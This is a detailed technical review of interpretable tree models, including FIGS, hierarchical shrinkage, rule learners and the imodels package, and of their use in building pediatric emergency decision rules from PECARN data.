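RuleFit, from 2008, grows many trees, breaks them up into rules, and fits a weighted sum of the rules with the lasso, a relative of ridge regression whose penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, dropping those rules from the model. Tan and colleagues object that RuleFit fixes the depth of the trees, and so the complexity of the rules, in advance, while FIGS goes deeper only where that reduces the error. Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, point out that RuleFit can't shorten the rules it extracts, and that the computation it needs typically limits it to trees of at most three levels.

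Liu and colleagues' method still starts from a large model, but it chooses the number of rules and the length of each rule together. They tested it by predicting household income in an American survey of 4,000 people. A small tree with four rules explained 28% of the variation in income among people it had not been fitted to. A boosted model of 500 trees explained 55%, but writing it out would take 32,000 rules. Ten rules extracted from the boosted model explained 50%. They also report that their method consistently beat algorithms that build small tree models directly from the data, as FIGS does. If this holds up, heavily pruning a large model may produce a better short model than building one directly.

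### Accuracy at a fixed size

Tan and colleagues tested FIGS on six classification datasets and nine regression datasets, ranging from 200 to 116,640 cases. They ran the experiment on six random divisions of each dataset, keeping 20% of the cases for testing each time. They compared FIGS with methods including CART, RuleFit and boosted stumps, which are trees with one split each. For each method, they plotted the score against the number of splits to compare models of equal size. They counted a RuleFit rule as one split even if it contained several conditions, which, if anything, favored RuleFit.

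On average, FIGS did best with very few splits, and its lead was larger on datasets with more cases. On two of the larger datasets, Credit (30,000 credit-card clients, 33 features) and Recidivism (6,172 people, 20 features), it beat a random forest of 100 trees while using fewer than 15 splits. Short rule lists had already matched random forests on similar recidivism records, which makes the Recidivism result less surprising.

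On Diabetes, the smallest classification dataset, FIGS did extremely well with fewer than ten splits and then began to overfit. The dataset covers 768 women from the Pima population in Arizona, of whom 268 developed diabetes within five years. With so few cases, limiting the number of splits helps accuracy as well as readability.

On the same dataset, Tan and colleagues compared one FIGS model with one CART tree. The AUCs were practically equal, at 0.820 for FIGS and 0.817 for CART, but the FIGS model had fewer features and fewer splits, and none of its trees combined two features. A reader can therefore see that each risk factor adds its own amount to the prediction. In a single tree, the effect of every factor below the top depends on the outcomes of the splits above it, even if it doesn't in reality.

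Tan and colleagues also simulated data from four known formulas, with 50 features and between 100 and 2,500 training cases. An additive model with one curve per feature predicted best when the outcome was a sum of 20 features, but did badly when the outcome depended on combinations of features. Random forests and XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, did badly on the sum and well on the combinations. FIGS was best or close to best on all four formulas at moderate sample sizes, which makes it a sensible choice when nobody knows which kind of pattern the data contain.

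### A harder test from outside

FIGS did less well in tests by another research group. *RO-FIGS* (Matjašec, Simidjievski and Jamnik, 2025) compared 11 methods on 22 classification datasets by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. FIGS had an average rank of 4.5, where higher is better, below a single decision tree (5.3), a random forest (6.1) and the boosting program CatBoost (8.5).

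Four of the datasets show how varied the results were. The number of splits is in brackets.

| Dataset | Single tree | FIGS | Random forest | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donation | 63.3% (30) | 65.0% (7) | 63.0% (1,710) | 60.3% (1,082) |
| Credit approval | 83.9% (17) | 85.4% (5) | 86.4% (2,167) | 86.8% (1,446) |
| Tic-tac-toe | 92.2% (33) | 84.3% (19) | 95.9% (17,076) | 99.9% (4,788) |
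| Monks-2, a logic problem | 94.6% (44) | 63.7% (18) | 74.9% (12,997) | 78.3% (6,440) |

Much of the difference comes from size. Matjašec and colleagues limited FIGS to 20 splits but let the single tree grow far larger. In tuning, they also penalised FIGS for every split they allowed it, but penalised the single tree only for its depth, and a tree six levels deep can contain 63 splits. The tic-tac-toe task is to recognise boards on which one player has won. There are eight winning lines of three squares, and a separate tree for each line needs three splits, so the full rule takes 24 splits, four more than the limit for FIGS.

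This test therefore doesn't contradict the comparison at equal size, but it shows that a limit of 20 splits can greatly reduce accuracy on some tasks, and that a modeller has to measure the loss each time. On six of the 22 datasets, FIGS grew only one tree in every round of testing, which makes it equivalent to CART with a limit on splits.

Matjašec and colleagues proposed their own extension, RO-FIGS, in which a split can test a weighted sum of several features. It had the highest average rank, 8.8, although its lead over CatBoost and the random forest was not statistically significant. On the diabetes data it used one split, on a weighted sum of glucose, age and body mass index. On a dataset of spam emails, however, the average split combined about 31 features. Nobody can read such a split at a glance, so the number of splits is not a fair measure of how readable that model is.

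### Bagging-FIGS

If accuracy matters more than keeping the model short, the modeller can remove the limit on splits, but then FIGS overfits. Bagging-FIGS counters this the way random forests do. It fits 100 FIGS models, each to a random resample of the data, chooses every split from a random subset of the features, and averages the predictions.

Tan and colleagues found that, with all programs at their default settings, Bagging-FIGS had an average AUC 0.013 higher than a random forest and 0.015 higher than XGBoost. This supports the idea that sums of trees suit real data, but it doesn't help someone who needs a transparent model, because 100 sums of trees grown without limit are as opaque as any forest. Bagging-FIGS was also only about as accurate as a readable additive model with one curve per feature.

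*FIGS*, a blog post introducing the method (Singh, Tan and Yu, 2022), advertises "XGBoost-level performance with the interpretability and speed of CART". A short FIGS model is interpretable, and it may also match XGBoost's performance on a dataset like Credit. But the version that reliably matched XGBoost across many datasets is unreadable.

### Why a sum of trees needs less data

The harm from duplicated subtrees can also be expressed mathematically. In *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021) studied outcomes that are the sum of one smooth curve per feature, plus noise. They divided a tree's expected squared error into two parts. The first comes from coarse leaves, which give the same prediction to cases with different expected outcomes. The second comes from noise in the leaf averages and is proportional to the number of leaves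 divided by the number of cases. Adding leaves reduces the first part but increases the second.

If a good prediction requires dividing each of ten features into four ranges, a single tree needs a leaf for every combination of ranges, which makes 4¹⁰, or about a million. Ten separate trees, one per feature, need four leaves each, 40 in total, and each leaf can average over about a quarter of the cases.

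More generally, suppose there are s features, each with k ranges. The coarseness shrinks as 1/k². In a single tree with n cases, the noise grows as kˢ/n, and the k that best balances the two gives an error of about n^(−2/(s+2)). In a sum of s trees, the noise grows only as s·k/n, and the best k gives an error of about s·n^(−2/3).

With ten features, the single tree's error falls as n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 2⁶ = 64 times as much data. The error of the sum falls as n^(−2/3), so halving it takes 2^1.5, or about 2.8 times as much. These rates don't determine which model is better on a particular dataset of, say, 500 patients.

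No choice of splits can beat the single-tree rate, even one made with knowledge of the true formula, so greedy search does not cause the limit. Tan, Agarwal and Yu attribute it to averaging only within each leaf, which ignores information about the same feature in the other leaves. The proof assumes that one sample of cases determines the splits and a different sample determines the leaf values, whereas CART normally uses the same cases for both. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) cites substantial gains in accuracy and compactness from algorithms that search for the best possible tree, and introduces faster ones, but on additive data even the best single tree faces the same limit.

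The faster rate for sums needs stronger assumptions. Tan and colleagues assume that the features form statistically independent blocks and that each block contributes its own smooth term to the outcome. They also assume a hypothetical oracle that uses the true formula to choose the shape of every tree, so only the leaf values have to be estimated from the data. The theorem shows that a good sum of trees exists, but not that FIGS will find it. Tan and colleagues say that the growing procedure is too complex for them to prove a comparable result about FIGS itself.

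"Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums" proves that, with independent blocks of features and unlimited data, no tree in a FIGS model mixes features from different blocks, a property it calls disentanglement. The toy example shows the main idea of the proof. Splitting on X2 inside a leaf of the X1 tree reduced the error by half as much as the same split in a new tree, because the leaf held half the cases. When a feature is unrelated to those already in a tree, splitting on it in a new tree always reduces the error more.

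Real features are rarely independent. Loss of consciousness and altered mental status, for example, tend to occur in the same patients. Hospitals also have limited data. So the theorem explains why FIGS might separate effects, but does not guarantee that it has done so in a given model. There is some practical evidence that FIGS helps, since it repeated the same split less often than CART did on all the datasets Tan and colleagues studied.

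Even a clean separation is not evidence about causes. Tan and colleagues write that there is no reason in advance to think a sum of trees reflects the process behind the data better than a single tree. The two diabetes models, for example, have different structures but predict equally well, so their scores cannot show which is closer to how the disease develops. The same caution applies to G-FIGS, a variant that fits a separate sum to each group of patients, even where its trees match familiar clinical categories. Tan and colleagues advise trusting a model's structure only if the model predicts well and agrees with what specialists already know.

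## 2021 to 2026: shrinking tree predictions, and the open libraries

FIGS improves on a single tree by changing its structure. *Hierarchical Shrinkage* (Agarwal, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a simpler fix that keeps every test in the tree and changes only the numbers in the leaves.

### Why small leaves mislead

Suppose four training patients reach a leaf and all four are injured. The tree predicts a 100% risk for every later patient who reaches that leaf. But if the true risk in that group is 60%, all four would still be injured about 13% of the time. The more splits CART tries, the more groups it finds that look extreme only by chance.

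The usual remedies are to stop growing the tree early or to cut off branches afterwards (pruning). Either would merge the four patients back into a larger group and lose any real difference between them and the rest. Hierarchical shrinkage keeps the leaf but moves its prediction towards the averages of the larger groups above it.

Agarwal and colleagues call the method "post-hoc" because it acts on a finished tree. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, it changes the predictions themselves, and the corrected tree is still the complete model. The correction takes one pass through the tree and needs only the average outcome and number of cases in each group, so a hospital could apply it without the original patient records.

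### The formula

A prediction starts from the average of the root, which contains all the cases, and adds a reduced version of each change on the way down to the leaf:

prediction = m₀ + (m₁ − m₀)/(1 + λ/N₀) + (m₂ − m₁)/(1 + λ/N₁) + …

Here m₀ is the root's average, m₁, m₂ and so on are the averages of the successively smaller groups on the path, and each N is the number of cases in the group being split. The modeller usually chooses the penalty λ by cross-validation. The sum equals the leaf's average when λ is zero, and a very large λ gives every case roughly the root's average.

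For example, a tree might have a root of 100 patients with an average of 0.30, a group of 20 below it with an average of 0.60, and a leaf of four below that with an average of 1.0. With λ = 20, the step from the root to the group of 20 adds 0.30/(1 + 20/100) = 0.25. The step from that group to the leaf adds 0.40/(1 + 20/20) = 0.20. The leaf's prediction is 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.75.

XGBoost uses a cruder correction, which pulls each leaf straight towards the overall average. In the example this gives 0.30 + 0.70/(1 + 20/4), or about 0.42. That shrinks the prediction too much, because the 20 patients in the group above the leaf averaged 0.60, and the correction leaves out the 16 of them who are not in the leaf. Hierarchical shrinkage keeps most of the step based on 100 patients and halves the step based on only 20.

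A weakness of the formula is that it uses the size of the group being divided rather than the size of the leaf. If the tree had split the same four patients directly from the root, their prediction would be 0.30 + 0.70/1.2 = 0.88, although the evidence about them would be no stronger. Setting a minimum leaf size guards against this.

### The link to ridge regression

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the formula is equivalent to ridge regression with one feature per split. Each feature is positive for cases on one side of its split, negative for those on the other, and zero for those that never reach it, and its exact values depend on the group sizes. In the example, the top split separates 20 patients from 80, so its feature is 2 for the 20 and −0.5 for the 80. The lower split separates four patients from 16, so its feature is 2 for the four, −0.5 for the 16 and 0 for everyone else.

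Ordinary regression on these features gives weights of 0.15 and 0.20, which reproduce the original tree: 0.30 + 2 × 0.15 + 2 × 0.20 = 1.0 for the leaf of four. Ridge regression with λ = 20 reduces the weights to 0.125 and 0.10, which lowers the sum to 0.75. The features are uncorrelated in the training data, so ridge regression sets each weight independently.

This helps explain why one penalty can work for the whole tree. With a single feature, the best ridge penalty is the noise variance divided by the square of the true weight, so one λ works well if this ratio is similar at every split. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the noise should be similar across the tree if the algorithm stops splitting by an impurity criterion, and that the squares of the true weights shrink slowly, roughly as 2^(−2d/p) at depth d with p features. With ten features, the square only halves over five levels. In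 the cruder correction, each leaf's weight depends on that leaf's average. These weights can differ greatly, so a penalty that suits one leaf may be wrong for another.

The argument about the penalty is rough. It assumes that the tree splits groups fairly evenly and that separate data determine the splits and the leaf values. It is also weaker when there are few features, because with three features the square falls to a tenth over five levels. Tan, Agarwal and Yu had earlier attributed the slow learning of single trees to averaging only within each leaf. Agarwal and colleagues present shrinkage as a way past that limit. They support this with experiments but do not prove a faster rate.

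### How much it helps

The experiments covered 16 datasets of 200 to 20,640 cases, eight with yes/no outcomes and eight with numerical ones. Agarwal and colleagues randomly split each dataset ten times, fitting on two thirds of the cases and testing on the rest. For CART trees with 15 leaves, shrinkage raised the AUC by an average of 6.2% and R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains, by an average of 9.8%. These are relative gains, so 6.2% would raise an AUC of 0.70 to about 0.74. Pruned trees gained about as much (6.5% and 10.1%), so shrinkage has a benefit that pruning does not provide. Shrinkage didn't make predictions worse on any dataset.

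The AUC depends only on how a model ranks cases, so shrinkage must have improved the ranking. An ordinary tree gives the same top score to every leaf whose training patients were all injured, whether injuries were common or fairly rare in the surrounding branch. Shrinkage gives those leaves different scores.

Shrinkage helped more on small datasets and in trees with many leaves. This makes it useful to a hospital with a few hundred patients, but less useful for a tree with four leaves, where each leaf usually holds enough cases for a reliable average. Because shrinkage reduces the harm from overfitting, cross-validation may select a larger tree, which is harder to read.

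Agarwal and colleagues also improved random forests by applying the correction to every tree. On all but one dataset, this improved accuracy more than tuning the depth of the trees or the number of features tried at each split. A shrunken forest often matched an ordinary one five times its size. On the diabetes data, with only two features, the AUC rose from 0.733 to 0.787.

They tested the stability of explanations by fitting forests to 100 random divisions of each dataset and measuring how much the SHAP values of the same 50 patients varied. The values varied less after shrinkage, even on datasets where accuracy hardly changed. Some of this reduction is automatic, because shrinkage makes predictions less extreme and SHAP then has smaller amounts to divide among the features. A forest that gave everyone the same prediction would have perfectly stable explanations. The result is still useful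 to someone who has to explain a forest, because accuracy did not fall, but a shrunken forest is as opaque as before.

### imodels, imodelsX and InterpretML

Hierarchical shrinkage and FIGS are part of imodels, a free Python package. Singh, Nasseri and colleagues wrote in *imodels* (2021) that code for transparent models was often hard to find, use and compare. The models in their package all use the same commands as scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library, with "fit" to learn from data and "predict" to apply the result. A researcher who has written a test for a random forest can run it on FIGS by changing only the model's name in the code.

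Version 3.0.4 on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, has more than 20 methods, including rule sets, rule lists, trees, additive models and a wrapper that applies hierarchical shrinkage to any scikit-learn tree or forest. One command prints any rule-based model as a table. In the documentation's example, a FIGS model for neck injuries has seven rows. A patient with signs of nerve damage (0.427), no high-risk diving accident (−0.008) and neck pain (0.058) scores 0.477.

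Two of the newer methods came out of an "autoresearch loop", an automated process of changing and testing an algorithm. One of them, FastRiskScore, builds a short list of conditions, each worth a small whole number of points. On 27 datasets, it ran about 225 times faster than the algorithm it started from. It also fitted the training data better, though a better fit does not establish that it predicts new cases better.

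The package is in active use. As of November 2026, Ecosyste.ms' *JOSS* listing of research software showed 22,963 downloads in a month and 281 code changes in a year. One contributor made almost 90% of those changes, so the project depends heavily on a single person.

A companion package for text, imodelsX, dates from 2022. The tools described on GitHub include Aug-Linear, which uses a language model to fit a better linear model. Besides transparent prediction, the package has tools that explain opaque text models or search for prompts. When Ecosyste.ms checked it in April 2025, the latest change was a month old.

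InterpretML, which implements the explainable boosting machine, also has a scikit-learn style interface. It includes both transparent models and post-hoc methods such as SHAP, and Nori and colleagues made ease of comparison a design principle. A user can therefore check whether an additive model predicts as well as a black box before deciding to explain the black box. Version 0.7.7, described in *github interpretml/interpret v0.7.7* (2026), came out in March 2026 with faster predictions, especially for single cases. According to InterpretML's *Releases*, an earlier version removed a rule-list method from the documentation because the outside package it relied on no longer seemed to have active maintainers. A hospital that had already fitted a short rule list could still apply it on paper, which it couldn't do with a forest.

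### A test in hip and knee surgery

Researchers outside the group that developed these methods have used them on hospital data. Campagner, Milella and colleagues (2024), in *Second opinion machine learning for fast-track pathway assignment*, studied hip and knee replacement patients at an orthopaedic hospital in Milan. Doctors had assigned all of them to a "fast-track" pathway, which gets patients moving soon after surgery. The models predicted whether a patient's physical health score would improve meaningfully within three months, to give a second opinion on the doctor's choice.

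They used 899 patients from 2018 to 2020, a quarter of them for testing, and then tested the same models on 1,589 later patients.

| Model | AUC, 2018–2020 test patients | AUC, 2021–2023 patients |
|---|---|---|
| FIGS | 0.852 | 0.813 |
| Random forest | 0.848 | 0.812 |
| Logistic regression | 0.831 | 0.811 |
| Tree with hierarchical shrinkage | 0.804 | 0.812 |
| Ordinary tree | 0.769 | 0.794 |

Campagner and colleagues call FIGS significantly better than the other models, based on error margins of about 0.002. With only about 225 test patients, a standard formula gives margins closer to 0.05, so FIGS's small lead over the forest is weak evidence that it performs better. The later patients provide better evidence because there are more of them. The four best models in the table performed almost equally on that group, so the hospital would have lost no measurable performance by choosing a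 transparent one.

These results don't show that the models would improve care. The study used past records from one hospital, and no doctor used the predictions. It included no patients on the usual pathway, so a prediction of "no improvement" doesn't mean the patient would do better on that pathway. The FIGS model relied most on the physical score before surgery and on whether the joint was a hip or a knee. Patients who improved started with a lower average physical score than those who didn't (30.9 against 38.8), so a doctor reading the model might reasonably ask whether it mainly identifies people with more room to improve.

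### Twelve methods on eight datasets

A much larger comparison gave less favourable results for FIGS and shrunken trees. Kumar and colleagues ran it to find a starting point for CLIPPER, their method in which a language model writes the rules. They tested 12 ways of fitting rules and trees on eight tabular datasets, covering outcomes such as recidivism, stroke and loan repayment. They used up to five training sizes, with ten random training samples for each, and completed 4,510 runs.

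They found SLIPPER, a method from 1999, to be the strongest rule learner, followed by CORELS. Like CLIPPER, SLIPPER adds one rule at a time and reweights the cases after each. Each rule also has a weight, and the prediction for a case depends on the sum of the weights of the rules that match it. The average percentage of wrong predictions was as follows.

| Method | 250 training cases | 1,200 training cases |
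|---|---|---|
| RuleFit | 22.2 | 21.8 |
| Boosted stumps | 22.4 | 21.7 |
| SLIPPER | 23.1 | 22.0 |
| CORELS | 24.3 | 23.0 |
| FIGS | 24.4 | 22.0 |
| Tree with hierarchical shrinkage | 25.6 | 22.8 |

The right-hand column leaves out one dataset that was too small. RuleFit and boosted stumps made fewer errors than SLIPPER, but Kumar and colleagues classed them, along with FIGS and the shrunken tree, as ensembles rather than rule learners. They could also be longer, with up to 30 rules for RuleFit and 15 stumps for boosting, while SLIPPER averaged seven or eight rules. FIGS, with at most 12 splits, did poorly on 250 cases but tied with SLIPPER on 1,200. The shrunken tree did worse than both at each size.

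The scoring partly explains these results. Lowering a leaf's prediction from 1.0 to 0.75 can improve the ranking of patients, but the yes/no answer at a cutoff of 0.5 stays the same, so the error rate doesn't capture much of shrinkage's effect. On the stroke data, CORELS had an error of 4.9% at both sizes with no variation between runs, which is what a model gets by predicting "no stroke" for everyone. With 250 cases, FIGS had an error of 8.3% and the shrunken tree 9.3%, and that dataset alone accounts for more than the whole gap between FIGS and CORELS. The comparison also left out an ordinary CART tree, so it can't show whether shrinkage helped.

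Relying on a shared library's version of a method carries a risk. Kumar and colleagues got SLIPPER's strong results with their own implementation. The version in imodels 2.0.4 failed in 50 of its 380 runs, including every run on one dataset. A researcher who had tried only the library's version might have dismissed the method.

The ranking changed when the inputs were words. On five collections of messages and reviews, with 750 training texts, the shrunken tree had an average error of 21.3%, compared with 26.0% for SLIPPER. However, the tree's input included a numerical weight for each word, while SLIPPER's recorded only which words were present.

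## 2022 to 2024: emergency rules for injured children, rebuilt and stress-tested

A hospital choosing an emergency rule cares more about how many injured children the rule would miss than about its average accuracy. From 2022, researchers tried several of the newer tree methods on this problem, using data from the Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network (PECARN), a group of American hospitals that pool patient data for research. PECARN already had short bedside rules, including the 2009 rules for head injuries, so the new models had a strong baseline to beat.

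### The head and abdominal rules

The 2009 rule for children aged two and over also has six criteria. Kuppermann and colleagues found that an older child is at very low risk if they have normal mental status, no loss of consciousness, no vomiting, no severe mechanism of injury, no signs of a fracture at the base of the skull, and no severe headache. In *Validation of Prediction Rules for Computed Tomography Use in Children*, Ugalde, Chaudhari and colleagues (2022) word each criterion as a question with fixed limits. For example, a headache is severe if the child rates it at least 8 out of 10, and a fall is severe if it is from more than five feet for an older child or more than three feet for an infant.

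Holmes, Lillis and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying children at very low risk of clinically important blunt abdominal injuries*, derived a similar rule from 12,044 children who had suffered a blow to the torso. Of these, 203 (1.7%) had an abdominal injury that needed prompt treatment, such as surgery or a blood transfusion. A child is at very low risk if all seven of these criteria hold, starting with the most important:

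1. No sign of injury on the abdominal wall, including marks from a seat belt
2. A score above 13 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness and has a maximum of 15
3. No abdominal tenderness
4. No sign of injury on the chest wall
5. No complaint of abdominal pain
6. No decreased breath sounds
7. No vomiting

The rule caught 197 of the 203 children, a sensitivity of 97%, and cleared 5,028 of the other 11,841, a specificity of 42.5%. Holmes and colleagues built it partly with an algorithm. They limited the candidates to findings on which different examiners agreed reasonably well, then applied binary recursive partitioning, the repeated splitting used in CART.

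Missed injuries and needless scans can both harm a child. Ugalde and colleagues describe brain and abdominal injuries as leading causes of death and disability in children over one, and missing an injury delays treatment. Needless scans expose children to radiation, for which Ugalde and colleagues cite estimates of up to one cancer for every 485 abdominal scans and one for every 960 head scans. *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* cites a much higher risk for head scans, one in 313, so the size of this harm is uncertain. Still, Medical Xpress (2009) reported that for children in the low-risk group, the risk of cancer from a head scan outweighed the risk of a serious brain injury.

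Missing an injury is worse for a child than a needless scan, but needless scans affect many more children. Suppose 10,000 children arrive with torso injuries and 170 of them need prompt treatment. If a rule's sensitivity falls from 97% to 90%, it misses about 12 more of the 170. If its specificity rises by ten percentage points, it clears about 980 more children who don't need treatment. Even if all 980 would otherwise have had a scan, clearing them prevents only about two cancers at the rate of one in 485. Researchers therefore usually require high sensitivity first, then look for the best specificity they can get.

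### Weighting children by resemblance

Infants can't say that their neck hurts, so a rule for them needs different criteria from a rule for older children. Fitting each group separately leaves little data for the infants, who made up only 1,167 of the 12,044 children in the abdominal study. Nasseri, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Group Probability-Weighted Tree Sums for Interpretable Modeling of Heterogeneous Data*, proposed a compromise called G-FIGS. It has two steps:

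1. Fit a model that estimates the probability that each child is under two, using the symptoms and circumstances but not the age.
2. Fit FIGS, which grows several small trees and adds their outputs, to all the children, with each child's probability as a weight.

The second step is then repeated for the older group, using the probability of being two or over.

The researchers already know every child's age. They use the probability to measure how closely a child resembles the members of an age group. In the head data, amnesia, a headache or a bicycle accident raised the probability that a child was older. An eight-year-old who fell off a bicycle and has a headache would get very little weight in the infants' model. A two-year-old who fell off a sofa and can't yet describe any symptoms might get almost as much weight as an infant.

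For example, suppose a leaf in the infants' model contains two infants, each weighted 0.9, and ten older children, each weighted 0.1. One infant and one older child are injured. The estimated risk from the infants alone is 50%, but there are only two of them. Counting all 12 children equally gives 17%. The weighted average is (0.9 + 0.1)/(1.8 + 1.0), or 36%.

Tan and colleagues, who included G-FIGS in their final paper on FIGS, found that the first step can separate the age groups too sharply. Random forests separated them so sharply that the groups shared little information, and logistic regression and boosted trees gave better final models. Tan and colleagues also gave injured children extra weight, about 112 times that of an uninjured child in the head data, to discourage the algorithm from missing them. As a result, the numbers in the leaves are not ordinary percentages of risk. The doctor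 does none of this weighting and uses the finished trees for the child's actual age group.

### Specificity at high sensitivity

Nasseri and colleagues tested G-FIGS on three PECARN datasets. The third covers injuries to the cervical spine, the part of the spine in the neck.

| Injury | Children | With the injury | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 42,428 | 376 (0.9%) | 61 |
| Abdomen | 12,044 | 203 (1.7%) | 21 |
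| Neck | 3,313 | 540 (16.3%) | 34 |

Tan and colleagues used data from 60% of the children to fit the models, 20% to choose settings and 20% for testing, and repeated this with ten random divisions. No model had more than 16 splits. They call this limit somewhat arbitrary, but found that 93% of 643 popular clinical instruments on the website MDCalc stay within it.

The table shows the best average specificity, in percent, that each method achieved at four minimum levels of sensitivity.

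| Injury and minimum sensitivity | CART | FIGS, all children together | FIGS, separate age groups | G-FIGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, 92% | 20.9 | 23.8 | 39.9 | 42.0 |
| Head, 94% | 14.8 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 23.0 |
| Head, 96% | 7.8 | 12.1 | 17.5 | 14.7 |
| Head, 98% | 2.1 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| Neck, 92% | 38.6 | 39.1 | 38.7 | 42.2 |
| Neck, 94% | 13.7 | 33.8 | 33.1 | 36.2 |
| Neck, 96% | 1.5 | 24.2 | 20.1 | 28.4 |
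| Neck, 98% | 1.1 | 16.7 | 3.9 | 15.7 |
| Abdomen, 92% | 11.8 | 32.1 | 18.8 | 29.7 |
| Abdomen, 94% | 2.7 | 13.7 | 9.2 | 18.8 |
| Abdomen, 96% | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 11.7 |
| Abdomen, 98% | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 3.0 |

G-FIGS came first in nine of the 12 rows. FIGS without the weights did better on neck injuries at the 98% level and abdominal injuries at the 92% level, and separate FIGS models did better on head injuries at the 96% level.

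The neck results are the most reliable because that dataset has the most injured children. Adding trees together helped a lot there. At 94% sensitivity, FIGS cleared 33.8% of the uninjured children and CART only 13.7%, with standard errors of 2.4 and 5.7 points. The weights raised the FIGS figure to 36.2%, a gain of about one standard error, so the evidence that the weights help is much weaker.

The results for infants alone are also mixed. On neck injuries, G-FIGS had a specificity of 65.9% for children under two, compared with 6.9% for a FIGS model fitted only to that age group, so borrowing information from older children clearly helped. But on head injuries, G-FIGS did worse than FIGS without the weights for infants, the group it is supposed to help. At 92% sensitivity, its specificity was 17.2%, compared with 36.3% for FIGS.

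At 98% sensitivity, all the methods are close to useless on head and abdominal injuries, because a rule that clears 3% of uninjured children would prevent hardly any scans. Specificity is this low partly because there were so few injured children. Each abdominal test set contained about 41, so missing one gives a sensitivity of 97.6%, and reaching 98% means catching every one. A small model also offers only a few possible cutoffs. If none of them catches enough injured children, the only option is to flag everyone, which gives a specificity of zero and lowers the average.

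### Reading the fitted models

The criteria mostly agree with medical knowledge. In the neck model for children under two, one tree covers signs and symptoms, another covers how the injury happened and how the child reached the hospital, and a third covers how serious the other injuries are. The model for older children includes neck pain and head pain, which the child has to report.

One of the trees for infants surprisingly lowers the predicted risk for children who arrived by ambulance or had taken a blow along the line of the spine. Tan and colleagues note that this tree raised specificity by 8.7 points and lowered sensitivity by only 0.4. A doctor might still object, as doctors did to the pneumonia model that gave asthmatics a lower risk. About 77% of the children in the dataset came by ambulance, and the pattern may reflect how the study selected its patients. The tree is short enough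 for a doctor to see the problem and ask for the tree to be removed.

Tan and colleagues also checked whether small errors in the data would change the neck model. They swapped the recorded outcomes of some children and measured what share of the features used by either the old or the new model appeared in both. With 5% of outcomes swapped, the overlap was 93% for infants but 64% for older children. They describe the model as stable, which fits the infants' model better than the one for older children.

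### The 2022 stress test

A prospective study, which applies a rule to new patients and waits for the outcomes, is slow and expensive. In *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children*, Kornblith, Singh and colleagues (2022) looked for a cheaper way to tell which rules merit such a study. They refitted the abdominal rule with several algorithms, then checked which criteria kept reappearing and how much each resulting rule's performance fell on other children.

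The researchers used 7,985 of PECARN's 12,044 children to develop new rules and the other 4,059 for internal validation. For an external test, they used 2,188 children from 14 trauma centres in a different network, the Pediatric Surgical Research Collaborative. Repeating PECARN's original procedure produced the same seven criteria in the same order.

| Rule | Sensitivity / specificity, development | Sensitivity / specificity, internal validation |
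|---|---|---|
| Original PECARN rule | 98% / 43% | 94% / 41% |
| RuleFit | 95% / 47% | 97% / 33% |
| Bayesian rule list | 89% / 59% | 90% / 58% |
| CART rule list | 94% / 29% | 91% / 28% |
| CART decision tree | 95% / 58% | 84% / 56% |
| Iterative random forest | 98% / 70% | 71% / 68% |

The iterative random forest, which regrows a forest several times and favours the features that mattered in the previous round, looked by far the best during development. It then missed about 20 of the 70 injured children in the validation group because it had overfitted the 133 in the development group. Its specificity barely changed, because it had thousands of uninjured children to learn from.

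Kornblith and colleagues left FIGS out of the comparison because it learned exactly the same rules as CART, which can happen when FIGS grows only one tree. On the same 12,044 children, Tan and colleagues had found that FIGS reached 32.1% specificity at 92% sensitivity, compared with 11.8% for CART. The advantage of FIGS on these data therefore seems to depend on choices such as the size limit and the extra weight for injured children.

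Three criteria appeared in the original rule and in all the best new ones: injury to the abdominal wall, a Glasgow Coma Scale score below 14, and abdominal tenderness. In the external test, these three alone caught 60 of the 62 children who needed prompt treatment, as many as the full rule with seven criteria. In the PECARN data, however, dropping the other four meant missing 11 more children, which Kornblith and colleagues considered unacceptable.

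The full rule caught those 11 among 203 injured children, so about three similar children would be expected among the 62 in the external group. If the two groups of patients were alike, the probability of finding none would be roughly 3%, which suggests that they differed. The external group came from major trauma centres, where 11.9% of the children had some abdominal injury, compared with 6.3% in PECARN. The centres also hadn't enrolled every eligible child in sequence. A criterion that keeps reappearing is probably good, but one that appears less often may still catch a few children whom the others miss.

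It is unclear how much the four extra criteria reduce specificity. Kornblith and colleagues report a specificity of 44% for both versions in the external test, but also write that the extra criteria reduce it substantially. Dropping criteria can only clear more children, so the short version's true specificity is probably higher than 44%.

The stress test correctly indicated which rules would hold up in the external test. The original rule, RuleFit and the Bayesian rule list did, while the performance of the other three fell sharply. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it covers only six rules, and Kornblith and colleagues say their method can't replace external validation.

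### The original rule beside G-FIGS

On internal validation, the original abdominal rule had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 41%. At the same sensitivity, G-FIGS had a specificity of only 18.8%. The comparison is unfair to G-FIGS, because PECARN derived its rule from all 12,044 children, including those in the validation group. The rule's apparent drop in sensitivity from 98% to 94% is also weak evidence of how it performs on new patients. Based on the percentages, two of the six children it missed were in the development group and four were in the smaller validation group.

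The tests also differed. G-FIGS was tested on ten small sets with about 41 injured children in each, so to reach 94% sensitivity it could miss at most two per set. Its 18.8% specificity had a standard error of 6.6 points. If the original rule went through the same procedure, its six misses would be spread randomly across the test sets, and its specificity would count as zero in any set with too many of them. Its average specificity would be roughly 38% at 94% sensitivity, 28% at 96%, and 11% at 98%. The procedure therefore explains much of the poor performance at 98%, but only a little of the gap at 94%.

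The rest of the gap probably exists because the original rule is better than the G-FIGS models. The rule was developed on data that included the test children, which could have given it an advantage, but it did just as well in the external test, with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 44% on new children.

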